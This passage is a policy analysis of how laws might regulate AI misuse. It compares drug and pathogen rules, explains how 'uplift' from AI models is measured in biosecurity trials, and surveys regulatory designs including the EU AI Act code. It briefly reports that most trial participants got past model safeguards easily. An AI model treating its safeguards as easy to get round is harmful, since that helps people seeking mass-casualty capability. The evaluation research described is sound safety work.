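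The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 bans the supply of any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, whether or not it resembles a banned drug. Read literally, that definition covers coffee and wine, so the Act relies on a list of exemptions, which includes alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines.

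Courts have applied the definition with little trouble. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) describes three kinds of legal challenge. In two, defendants claimed that nitrous oxide (laughing gas) was an exempt medicine or was not psychoactive as the Act defines it. The third questioned whether laboratory tests could prove that synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis, were psychoactive. The courts ruled each time that the Act covered the substances. The government had not needed to amend the exemptions, and the review found no evidence that they had failed to protect legitimate trade.

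The review compared conditions before and after the Act with its four aims:

| Aim | What the Home Office found |
|---|---|
| End open sales | Largely achieved. Police reported that 332 retailers had stopped selling and 31 shops had closed, though street dealers took over much of the trade |
| End the "cat and mouse" game with chemists | Not achieved. New substances kept appearing |
| Reduce use | Considerably lower among adults, mainly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 used the drugs; no significant change among children; unchanged or higher in prisons |
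| Reduce harm | Mixed. Fewer people sought treatment, and deaths fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland |

The Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. Transform's *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), a response from a group that campaigns for drug law reform, called the same findings an admission of "extensive failure". The Act came into force across the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group, and some of the changes might have happened without the Act.

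The second aim is closest to the dispute about AI. Chemists kept designing drugs around lists after the general ban, although the ban should have removed the reason to do so by making every new substance illegal already. The Home Office suggested two explanations. One is that drugs on the older list carry stronger penalties, so sellers still gain by staying off it. The other is that the market is global, so a substance that escapes another country's list is still worth making. Both could apply to AI. If a law required thorough testing for listed dangers but only one general paragraph about everything else, developers would have good reason to keep a danger off the list.

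The government kept using the older list alongside the general ban. In June 2017, for example, it moved 29 drugs onto the list after deciding there was enough evidence of harm. The general ban had already made supplying them illegal, so officials had time to gather that evidence.

The two systems sometimes conflicted. In December 2016 the government's drug advisers recommended a temporary listing for several substances, but the minister refused because it would have made possessing them in prison legal. The general ban forbade possession in prison but exempted listed drugs, and temporary listing did not forbid it. Drafters of AI laws could easily make the same mistake when they combine a general clause with specific ones.

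Enforcing a general ban also requires proof that a substance falls under it. Before prosecuting, police need a laboratory to match the suspect substance to a reference sample. If the substance is new, somebody first has to test whether it is psychoactive. The Act covers a new drug as soon as it is made, but nobody can enforce the ban on that drug until the test results are in.

### Pathogen research

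US oversight of dangerous biological research has also moved away from lists, but the list with the strongest legal force remains. It belongs to the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes the program as a partial exception to the lack of an overarching federal law with enforceable penalties. Most other rules are conditions on federal funding, so they generally don't cover privately funded research.

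Those funding rules have broadened in two steps. In May 2024 the Biden administration replaced a short list of dangerous pathogens with broad categories, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times. President Trump ordered a replacement a year later, and in July 2026 the United States Government (2026) published its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, describing it as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach".

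The new policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The definition has two parts:

- the research aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, the first of which is to enhance the agent's harmful consequences;
- it could lead to "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

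The policy therefore still has a list, but of effects instead of pathogens. SB 53 has a similar structure, though its harm threshold is numerical.

A list of effects may age better than a list of agents. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, notes that most of the seven categories had already appeared in a well-known 2004 report. He supports the policy partly because no number of lists could cover everything that biology will produce. Even so, its drafters added a footnote confirming that the first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, 19 months after scientists published their warning about them. Without the footnote, a reader might wonder whether making a new kind of organism "enhances" anything.

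#### Who applies the definition

The lead scientist on each project first judges whether it falls under the definition and confirms the result in writing. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the institution weighs the risks and benefits. An independent federal body then reviews the project before an agency can fund it. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that the definition did not apply.

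The duty continues after a project is funded. A scientist whose work unexpectedly starts to meet the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report such a result can lead to up to five years of ineligibility for federal life sciences funding, a heavy penalty for misjudging a definition that experts find unclear.

#### Objections and status

Officials and scientists disagree about how clear the definition is. ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, calls it "a single, clear standard" in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has campaigned for stricter controls, thinks agencies could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).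 The American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories could stop research the country needs to counter future outbreaks (ASM, 2026). In September, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommended that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria for applying the definition.

Lipsitch's doubt is hard to dismiss because he supports tighter rules. If agencies follow RAND's advice, the criteria will probably make the general standard work more like a list again, though one that officials can change without new legislation.

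Much depended on guidance that agencies had to issue by November 17, 2026. Institutions have until mid-January to set up their committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the largest public funder of biomedical research, kept flagged projects paused until NIH had its own requirements in place, so for those scientists a broad rule without guidance has meant waiting. The policy also acknowledges that stopping such research everywhere in the US, including privately funded work, would require further legislation.

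The policy applies to proposals to make a dangerous agent that was designed on a computer, but it does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new agents, unless a country or institution "of concern" is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that a White House group will instead monitor how AI and biology interact. The government thus kept its broad prohibition for laboratory work.

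### Where the comparison with AI fails

General bans paired with lists of what to inspect have worked reasonably well where officials can judge purpose. They can ask what a nerve agent was for, or why a shop sells packets of an unknown powder. The developer of a general-purpose AI model nearly always has a peaceful purpose, so a ban on building models *for* mass killing would cover almost no developers. Criminal law already deals with users who intend to kill.

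AI law also has no good equivalent of "types and quantities". Twenty tonnes of a chemical ingredient that nobody has ordered is suspicious, but a powerful model with millions of users looks the same whether or not one of them is planning a massacre. Developers do have a record of what people ask the models on their servers, and chemical inspectors have nothing similar. But those requests may all look harmless, and the developer gets no record when somebody downloads a model and runs it on their own computer.

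Prohibition by default would be even harder to apply to AI. The chemical treaty needs only four permitted purposes, and the UK drug law only a short list of exemptions. A law that banned AI assistance except for approved purposes would need to approve help with homework, tax returns, speeches and countless other tasks.

The pathogen policy comes closer because it doesn't depend on bad intentions. Its test is whether work has a substantial risk of a harmful outcome, and a regulator could apply the same test to training or releasing a model. But five experts can read and discuss a scientist's proposal for a particular project with a particular organism, while an AI developer would have to consider every project that any user might bring to the model. Biologists could also draw on decades of experience to list seven changes that make a pathogen more dangerous, but nobody has a comparable list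 of the ways general advice could help someone kill more than 50 people.

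## What uplift means and how it is measured

A regulator who can't judge an AI model by its purpose can still try to measure how much it helps people who want to do harm. For any one pathway, such as a biological weapon, that quantity is:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the baseline alone

Organisations use the word "uplift" in conflicting ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, RAND counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute looks at bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the word for changes in a model's own performance from one version to the next, which involves no people. Two developers who report "no uplift" could therefore mean different things.

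### From uplift to expected harm

The earlier calculation for burglaries, attempts × chance of success × harm per success, extends to several kinds of attacker and pathway:

added harm = Σ (n₁p₁h₁ − n₀p₀h₀)

In this formula, n is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. The subscript 1 marks values with the model, and 0 marks values without it. Σ adds up the results for every combination of actor and pathway. If the model changes only the chance of success, each term is attempts × uplift × harm per success.

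All the numbers in the following table are invented.

| Actor and pathway | Attempts a year | Chance without the model | Chance with it | Deaths per success | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, listed weapon | 50 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Skilled groups, listed weapon | 2 | 10% | 12% | 5,000 | 200 |
| Novices, unlisted means | 100 | 5% | 6% | 60 | 60 |
| Skilled groups, unlisted means | 2 | 20% | 22% | 1,000 | 40 |

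In the first row, the model triples a novice's chance of success, but the increase is only 0.2 percentage points. A critic could truthfully say that the model makes novices three times as dangerous, and its developer could reply that 997 out of 1,000 attempts would still fail. The number of added deaths depends on the percentage-point increase. Skilled groups' chance of success grows by a factor of only 1.2, but they add twice as many deaths as the novices because their chance rises by two percentage points and their attacks are deadlier.

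A rule that covers only the listed weapon would address 300 of the 400 added deaths. If the developer also tested only novices, its tests would reflect 100 of them.

The model might also encourage people to try. If novices made 100 attempts a year with the listed weapon instead of 50, the added deaths in the first row would be 250, not 100. An uplift trial can't detect this, because the researchers decide how many people take part.

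### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to models that anyone can download. Its term is marginal risk, the extra risk that such a model creates beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, a model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same information.

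Their framework has six steps:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The steps about defences are easy to overlook. A model may help a fraudster write a much more convincing email, but if a spam filter blocks it, that help produces no uplift in fraud. Models can also help defenders, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers do.

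Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They explain that those six studies aren't necessarily wrong, but they are insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk. Two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still finds that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison on release day isn't enough, because users may later modify an open model and weaken its safeguards.

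Judgements about marginal risk can also go out of date quickly. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automatically finding software vulnerabilities, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. By September 2026 OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. Astra is a closed model, so its rating doesn't contradict the earlier judgement, but few people would now rely on that judgement for the next generation of open models.

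### Choices that change the answer

Researchers have to choose whom to test, what to compare the model with, how much of the task to include and how to summarise the results. Each choice can change the measured uplift from large to small.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that evaluators should report uplift separately for different kinds of actor. A lone actor mainly gains information and still has to do the physical work. An organised group can divide the work among people with different skills. States may gain relatively less because they are already capable, but a modest improvement could matter more when combined with specialists and advanced laboratories.

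The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of people. Suppose a novice's chance of success is 0.1% with the internet, 0.25% with last year's model and 0.3% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 0.2 percentage points over the internet but only 0.05 over last year's model. A regulator who wants to know how much AI has added in total needs the first figure. The second is more useful for deciding whether to block the new model, but small increases can add up over successive releases. SB 53 partly avoids this problem because its exclusion for public information doesn't count other AI models as public sources.

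An attack has many steps, so a trial that tests only one may provide little information about the whole attack. If a plan has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole plan succeeds about 3% of the time. If a model raises one step to 90%, the plan succeeds about 6% of the time. Raising every step to just 60% increases the plan's chance of success to about 8%, so small improvements across many steps can matter more than a large improvement in one. But if the attacker cannot obtain an essential material, the plan fails no matter how much the model helps with the other steps.

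Average uplift can hide large gains for a few users. If a model does nothing for 95 users in 100 but raises the other five's chance of success from zero to 20%, the average uplift is one percentage point. Those five users matter most when the concern is mass harm, and a trial with ten participants might easily include none of them.

### The studies of 2024

In early 2024, RAND and OpenAI published two controlled studies that people often cited as evidence that models provided little biological uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises both. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. It found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were.

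OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students, giving some of them GPT-4 and internet access and the rest internet access alone. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided at most a mild uplift, because the differences were not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

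That correction is standard. A researcher who makes 20 comparisons should expect about one to look significant by chance, so each has to meet a stricter test. The stricter test also misses more real effects, especially in small groups. That tradeoff is reasonable in most research, where the main worry is a false discovery, but in a safety test, missing a real danger may be the worse mistake.

Kapoor and colleagues cited both studies as showing that models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for an attack. They thought it more important that information might not be a major barrier in the first place. Gupta and colleagues criticise the earlier research in general for using small groups and for not defining in advance how much uplift would count. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are far behind those of 2026.

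### The laboratory trial

If information isn't the main barrier, researchers need to measure uplift by watching people do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' automatic filters for dangerous biology requests were off. Participants worked without human guidance and had 39 four-hour sessions, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, to complete five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus.

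The researchers decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing the three core tasks. Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). In an analysis planned only after the trial, the researchers combined results from all five tasks and estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling.

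Other results favoured the models. Participants who had them did better on four of the five tasks and completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps more often. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used the models grew less convinced of the models' value over the weeks. The models often made mistakes that a novice couldn't recognise. Some participants may also have used them badly, since 40% never uploaded an image.

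The main result does not rule out uplift from models. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants based on expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

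The problem is much worse when success is rare. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.3% would need about 7,800 people in each group, for a total roughly a hundred times the number Hong and colleagues recruited. No one is likely to run such a trial, so researchers have to use tasks at which more people succeed and then judge what the results imply for harder ones.

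A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), says the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial also gave later researchers a measured baseline for what novices can do alone, which had been a major point of disagreement. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, so a developer that waited for such a trial before each release would rarely release a model. The team member suggests running one about every six months to check the quicker tests.

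Even a clear result would not show how much the danger had grown. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial of this kind with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The doubling is a judgement, not a measurement, but it makes sense that the two figures differ, because novices' laboratory skills are only part of the total risk.

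A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory also involved physical work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) defines real uplift as enabling an inexperienced person to do a complex task competently, which is harder than describing it. Gupta and colleagues report that the group with AI tended to do better, but that ten participants were too few to establish an effect.

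### Tests on a computer

Models helped far more in a study without laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with several models.

The paper describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", but that number is an odds ratio. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so 5% accuracy is odds of 1 to 19. Accuracy itself rose by 12 percentage points, to about 3.4 times its original level. A legislator who read only the paper's summary would overestimate the relative increase and would not learn how many percentage points accuracy rose.

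Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have made the novices look better than they were. On many tests, the models scored higher alone than with novices. Some novices apparently made the models' answers worse, so testing the models alone would have overstated what these users could do.

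The models gave no measurable benefit on one set of problems, where the group without them scored 58% and the group with them scored 53%. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper that explained the central method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage. If so, some of the uplift on other tests may have come from help with finding the right source, which a well-read friend could also give. This result is weak evidence, because a mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected it.

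Zhang and colleagues found that nearly 90% of participants with access to models reported no difficulty getting past the safeguards. Developers have changed their safeguards since, and the participants were answering test questions, not planning an attack. But a developer that measures a model's uplift with safeguards on should be careful about assuming that those safeguards will hold.

### Developers' own trials

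The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a trial that compared people with and without a model. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

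According to Gupta and colleagues, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. A plan that scores two and a half times as high isn't necessarily two and a half times as likely to work, since one serious mistake can ruin an otherwise good plan.

Anthropic added stronger safeguards when it released Opus 4, because it could "no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with basic scientific training. It did not claim to have shown that the uplift was dangerous. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model than its best, provides limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but it acknowledged some uncertainty.

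#### Amazon's threshold

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, of Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, reported the largest of these studies. In their trial, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Some used a model that Amazon had not yet released, and some used only a search engine. Others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

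The researchers decided in advance that uplift would count as "material" only if the difference was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, both for people who started with the model and for people who used it to revise. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans showed the least uplift. Amazon then changed the model and says it no longer exceeded the threshold when retested.

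Fixing the threshold in advance is an improvement because a company can't move it after seeing an inconvenient result. But 10% of the scale is a large difference when success is rare. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the rise from 0.1% to 0.3% in the invented example would be one-fiftieth of what the test requires, so a tripling of the risk could count as immaterial under the rule.

The grades were also uncertain. Technical experts gave the model-assisted biological plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while experts on terrorist operations gave them about 20%. Nobody carried out the plans, so no experiment could show which group was closer to the truth.

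Biology came last, though it comes first in most laws. This doesn't show that legislators were wrong to name it, because they were thinking largely of how many people a biological attack could kill, which an uplift trial doesn't measure. Another model might also produce a different ranking.

#### Another model as the baseline

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices drafted biological plans with either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, which served as the baseline. The novices did not know which model they were using. Reflection states that the study was not statistically significant and included no laboratory work.

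Anyone can already download Kimi K3, so comparing Beam with it suits Reflection's question about what releasing Beam would add. The comparison can't show whether the two models together make novices more dangerous than they were with the internet alone.

### Why novice trials don't settle expert uplift

Anthropic distinguishes two dangers that are often both called "uplift". According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of one of its system cards, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them. CB-2 concerns new weapons. A review by MCNAIR describes it as the point at which a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy one.

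A trial with novices mainly provides evidence about CB-1. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. A month earlier, it had said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it judged that this model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold either. These statements are consistent with the laboratory trial, which tested older models with novices.

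Experts might gain more than novices because they have skills that the novices lacked. Hong and colleagues point out that someone with training can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. An expert may also already have the manual skills that a model can't supply. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that experts can use AI agents to test and improve far more designs than before. But experts already know much of what a model would tell them. Whether they gain more overall probably varies by task, and nobody can infer it from the novices' results.

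Gupta and colleagues deliberately left experts out of Amazon's trial. They argue that experts can already plan such attacks, so including them would confuse existing ability with uplift. But a control group of experts would separate the two, just as a control group of novices does in a trial with novices. Their stronger reason is that most companies' safety frameworks are meant to assess whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat, which trials with experts don't measure. But that is a reason to test experts in a separate trial, and a regulator concerned with total harm would need both trials.

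Some studies have tested experts, mostly in planning exercises. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more than the students. Anthropic ran a virology uplift trial and exercises with experts for Claude Opus 4.5. It reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates did significantly better with a model than with the internet alone, though even their best plans were not fully viable. METR warns in its post that trials with expert teams will be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit, original research has no agreed measure of success, and the work needs closer oversight.

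The shortage of experts also affects judgements about CB-2. MCNAIR criticises Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 for depending heavily on exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. Ten careful specialists may well be right, but replacing one or two of them could change the conclusion.

This gap in the evidence matters for the dispute over lists, because a means of mass harm that no legislator has named would most likely come from a capable team working on something new. Existing trials measure uplift for novices working with known weapons far better than they measure it for such a team.

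### Measuring uplift without a named task

Evaluators must decide what counts as success before they can calculate the chance of it. The first step in Kapoor and colleagues' framework is to name the threat, and they admit that the framework doesn't account for "unknown unknowns". In Amazon's trial, the organisers chose each participant's weapon and target. If the model could have suggested a more dangerous means outside the four categories, the trial would not have revealed it.

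If researchers let participants choose their own means of causing harm, graders would have to estimate the chances of success for plans unlike any they had seen, and the trial might produce ideas that its organisers wanted to keep from attackers. Any new means that participants discovered could be added to a list, so such a trial is more useful for finding unlisted dangers than for measuring uplift across all of them.

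A safer test would give people unfamiliar but harmless projects, such as repairing a complicated machine or designing a water filter. If a model helped novices finish a wide range of these, it would probably help with some harmful projects too. Testers would still name specific tasks, but not dangerous ones. However, nobody knows how well success on harmless projects predicts success with weapons.

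#### General research ability

Tests of a model's own research ability are cheaper than uplift studies, and developers can run them on every model. *BioTIER* (2026) argues that uplift studies are too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace such tests. METR's post notes that models' scores are often highly correlated across fields, which suggests that general ability could give some warning about dangers nobody has tested for.

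The results so far are discouraging for attempts to quantify uplift. METR's post reports that by early 2025 one OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties. That model was among those available in the trial by Hong and colleagues, where novices gained no measurable advantage on the main outcome. In Amazon's trial, graders found expert-level instruction in all four fields, but only one field showed material uplift.

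Research ability may track expert uplift more closely, since experts are better at using the information a model provides, but this is largely untested. For now, a high score is a good reason to run an uplift trial, but it isn't reliable enough to replace one.

#### Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to measure than most dangerous abilities. Researchers can ask a model to change people's minds about a harmless subject and count how many it persuades. This measures the effect directly, so they don't need experts to guess whether a plan would work.

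A persuasive model could contribute to many pathways, whether or not they are listed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that insiders can get around identity checks, authorisation and monitoring, so someone who talked a laboratory employee into helping might not need much technical skill. But the trials described above didn't test whether persuasive help makes an attack more likely to succeed. Changing someone's mind about school uniforms is very different from recruiting an accomplice to mass murder. A rule based on persuasion scores would cover a model that excels at writing charity fundraising letters, and the regulator still couldn't estimate from those scores how many people the model could help someone kill.

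## How a rule based on uplift or outcomes would work

Since nobody can measure uplift across every pathway, a law meant to cover them all has to require something that a developer can do and a regulator can check. Legislators can choose from at least five designs. The European Union combines several of them in its AI Act and the accompanying code of practice.

### Five designs

#### A harm threshold with a catch-all clause

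The most direct design forbids developers from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of harm above a set threshold, however the harm is caused. SB 1047's catch-all provision came close to this. Such a rule would be easier to enforce after a disaster, when a regulator could count the victims and read the developer's internal messages. To act earlier, the regulator would have to convince a court that the danger was real and large enough, perhaps relying on one scientist's warning.

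An uplift test would narrow the rule to models that materially raise someone's chance of causing that much harm, compared with a stated baseline. But uplift is hard to measure. Even the laboratory trial with 153 novices would probably have failed to detect a real doubling of the odds of success. With evidence like that, most cases would depend on who has the burden of proof, because a regulator who had to prove uplift would nearly always lose, and so would a developer who had to disprove it. Uplift may work better as a limited defence, like SB 53's exclusion for public information. A developer could often establish that defence by using a search engine and a library catalogue to show that the information was already public.

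#### A duty to search for unlisted risks

This design requires a developer to look for unlisted dangers before each major release, record what it finds and respond. The regulator can use the developer's records to show a breach, without having to prove that a danger exists.

A company has little reason to search well under such a rule, because anything it finds will create work and perhaps legal trouble. Legislators could reduce this problem by giving part of the search to outsiders and requiring the company to respond in writing to each serious finding. They would still need a threshold for serious findings.

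#### Compute or general capability as the trigger

A law can also impose general duties on every model above a certain size or level of ability, without specifying how it might do harm. Size is easier to check than ability. CSET notes that training compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, that regulators can measure it fairly easily, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers.

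According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators could roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources that went into it when developers made progress mainly by enlarging the first stage of training. Such predictions are less useful now that developers also improve models through later training and by letting them compute for longer before they answer. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold but outperformed many frontier models at coding.

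They also list questions that lawyers would have to settle under a compute threshold, such as whether the computing power used to generate artificial training data counts, and whether the repeated part of a training run counts twice if the run fails and the company restarts it from an earlier point. A company near the threshold will choose whichever answers keep its model below it.

A threshold based on dangerous capabilities avoids these questions but creates a worse incentive. If the law applies only once a developer discovers that its model is dangerous, the developer has a reason not to find out. A threshold based on general ability, such as scores on a broad set of tests, should give developers less reason to avoid testing, because companies want to know and advertise how capable their models are.

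#### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law apply to companies instead of models. Their sample text covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion, a figure they call illustrative, on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A regulator can check a company's spending from its accounts without understanding how the company trains its models.

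They compare AI with medicine and finance. Regulators approve medicines one product at a time, since a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's safe product can quickly become risky if the bank's controls fail, so financial regulators supervise the institution. AI developers are more like banks because they keep changing their models and safeguards after release.

An entity-based law can also cover dangers that don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an important training method, or a new employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only when used together, if one has hazardous knowledge and the other is good at carrying out long tasks. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies report new capabilities at regular intervals and before any major decision likely to create a substantial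 risk. A company then couldn't avoid reporting by describing a new model as an update to an old one.

A company could try to evade the law by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the split would be obvious.

But an entity-based trigger doesn't determine which dangers the company must address. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the duties open, and say they could range from simple disclosure to the supervision that nuclear plants receive. The FRONTIER Act already bases its heavier duties on company size and spending, but applies them to a closed list of pathways.

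#### A list that an agency may extend

A legislature could keep a list of named harms but let an agency add to it. Developers would still know what to test for, and a breach would be as easy to show as under any named-harm rule. The protection would depend on how quickly the agency noticed a danger and acted. An emergency power to list a danger for a few months while officials gather evidence would help the agency act sooner.

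In the United States, such a power needs careful drafting. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses two changes in how courts treat agencies. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and they look for clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. An agency that relied on vague wording to add a danger could easily lose in court. Congress could reduce that risk by granting the power expressly and stating the test for adding a danger, for example that it could plausibly kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

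The body that keeps the list could also be a self-regulatory organisation, like those that write rules for American stockbrokers. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering one for AI. Its rules would bind every frontier developer, subject to appeal to a government supervisor and then to federal court. Companies would know about new dangers early, but they would also help decide whether to list them. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body.

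| Design | Developer's duty | When it applies | What a regulator must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold with catch-all | Avoid unreasonable risk of very large harm | Before release | A real danger above the threshold, and too little care |
| Duty to search | Look for unlisted dangers and respond to findings | Before major releases | No proper search, or an ignored finding |
| Compute or capability trigger | Whatever duties the law attaches | Once a model crosses the line | That the model crossed the line, and a missed duty |
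| Entity-based trigger | Duties that cover the whole company | While the company is above the spending line | Spending above the line, and a missed duty |
| Extendable list | Test for and guard against listed dangers | From the date of listing | A listed danger, and missing tests or safeguards |

### The European hybrid

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a systemic risk without listing any weapons. The risk must:

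- be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models;
- have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
- be able to spread at scale through the businesses and people who use or build on the model.

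The first condition works somewhat like an uplift test. If a much weaker model could give the same help, the risk is arguably not specific to advanced capabilities, and developers of advanced models have no systemic-risk duty to address it. The EU AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory text, says systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" examples such as major accidents and harm to democratic processes.

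Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model counts as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can designate others with equivalent capabilities or impact. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, is presumed to qualify. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the Commission can amend the Act's thresholds itself, whereas SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. That power affects which models the rules cover, but the Act's definition of systemic risk already leaves open which dangers count.

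#### Four specified risks and a search for others

The code of practice turns this definition into a procedure. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

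The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* specifies four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines the CBRN and cyber risks in terms of uplift, including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact an attacker could achieve. The chapter gives no figure for "significantly".

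Before releasing a model, a signatory must:

1. compile a list of possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society;
2. decide which of them are systemic, considering for instance how fast the harm could happen and whether anyone could reverse it;
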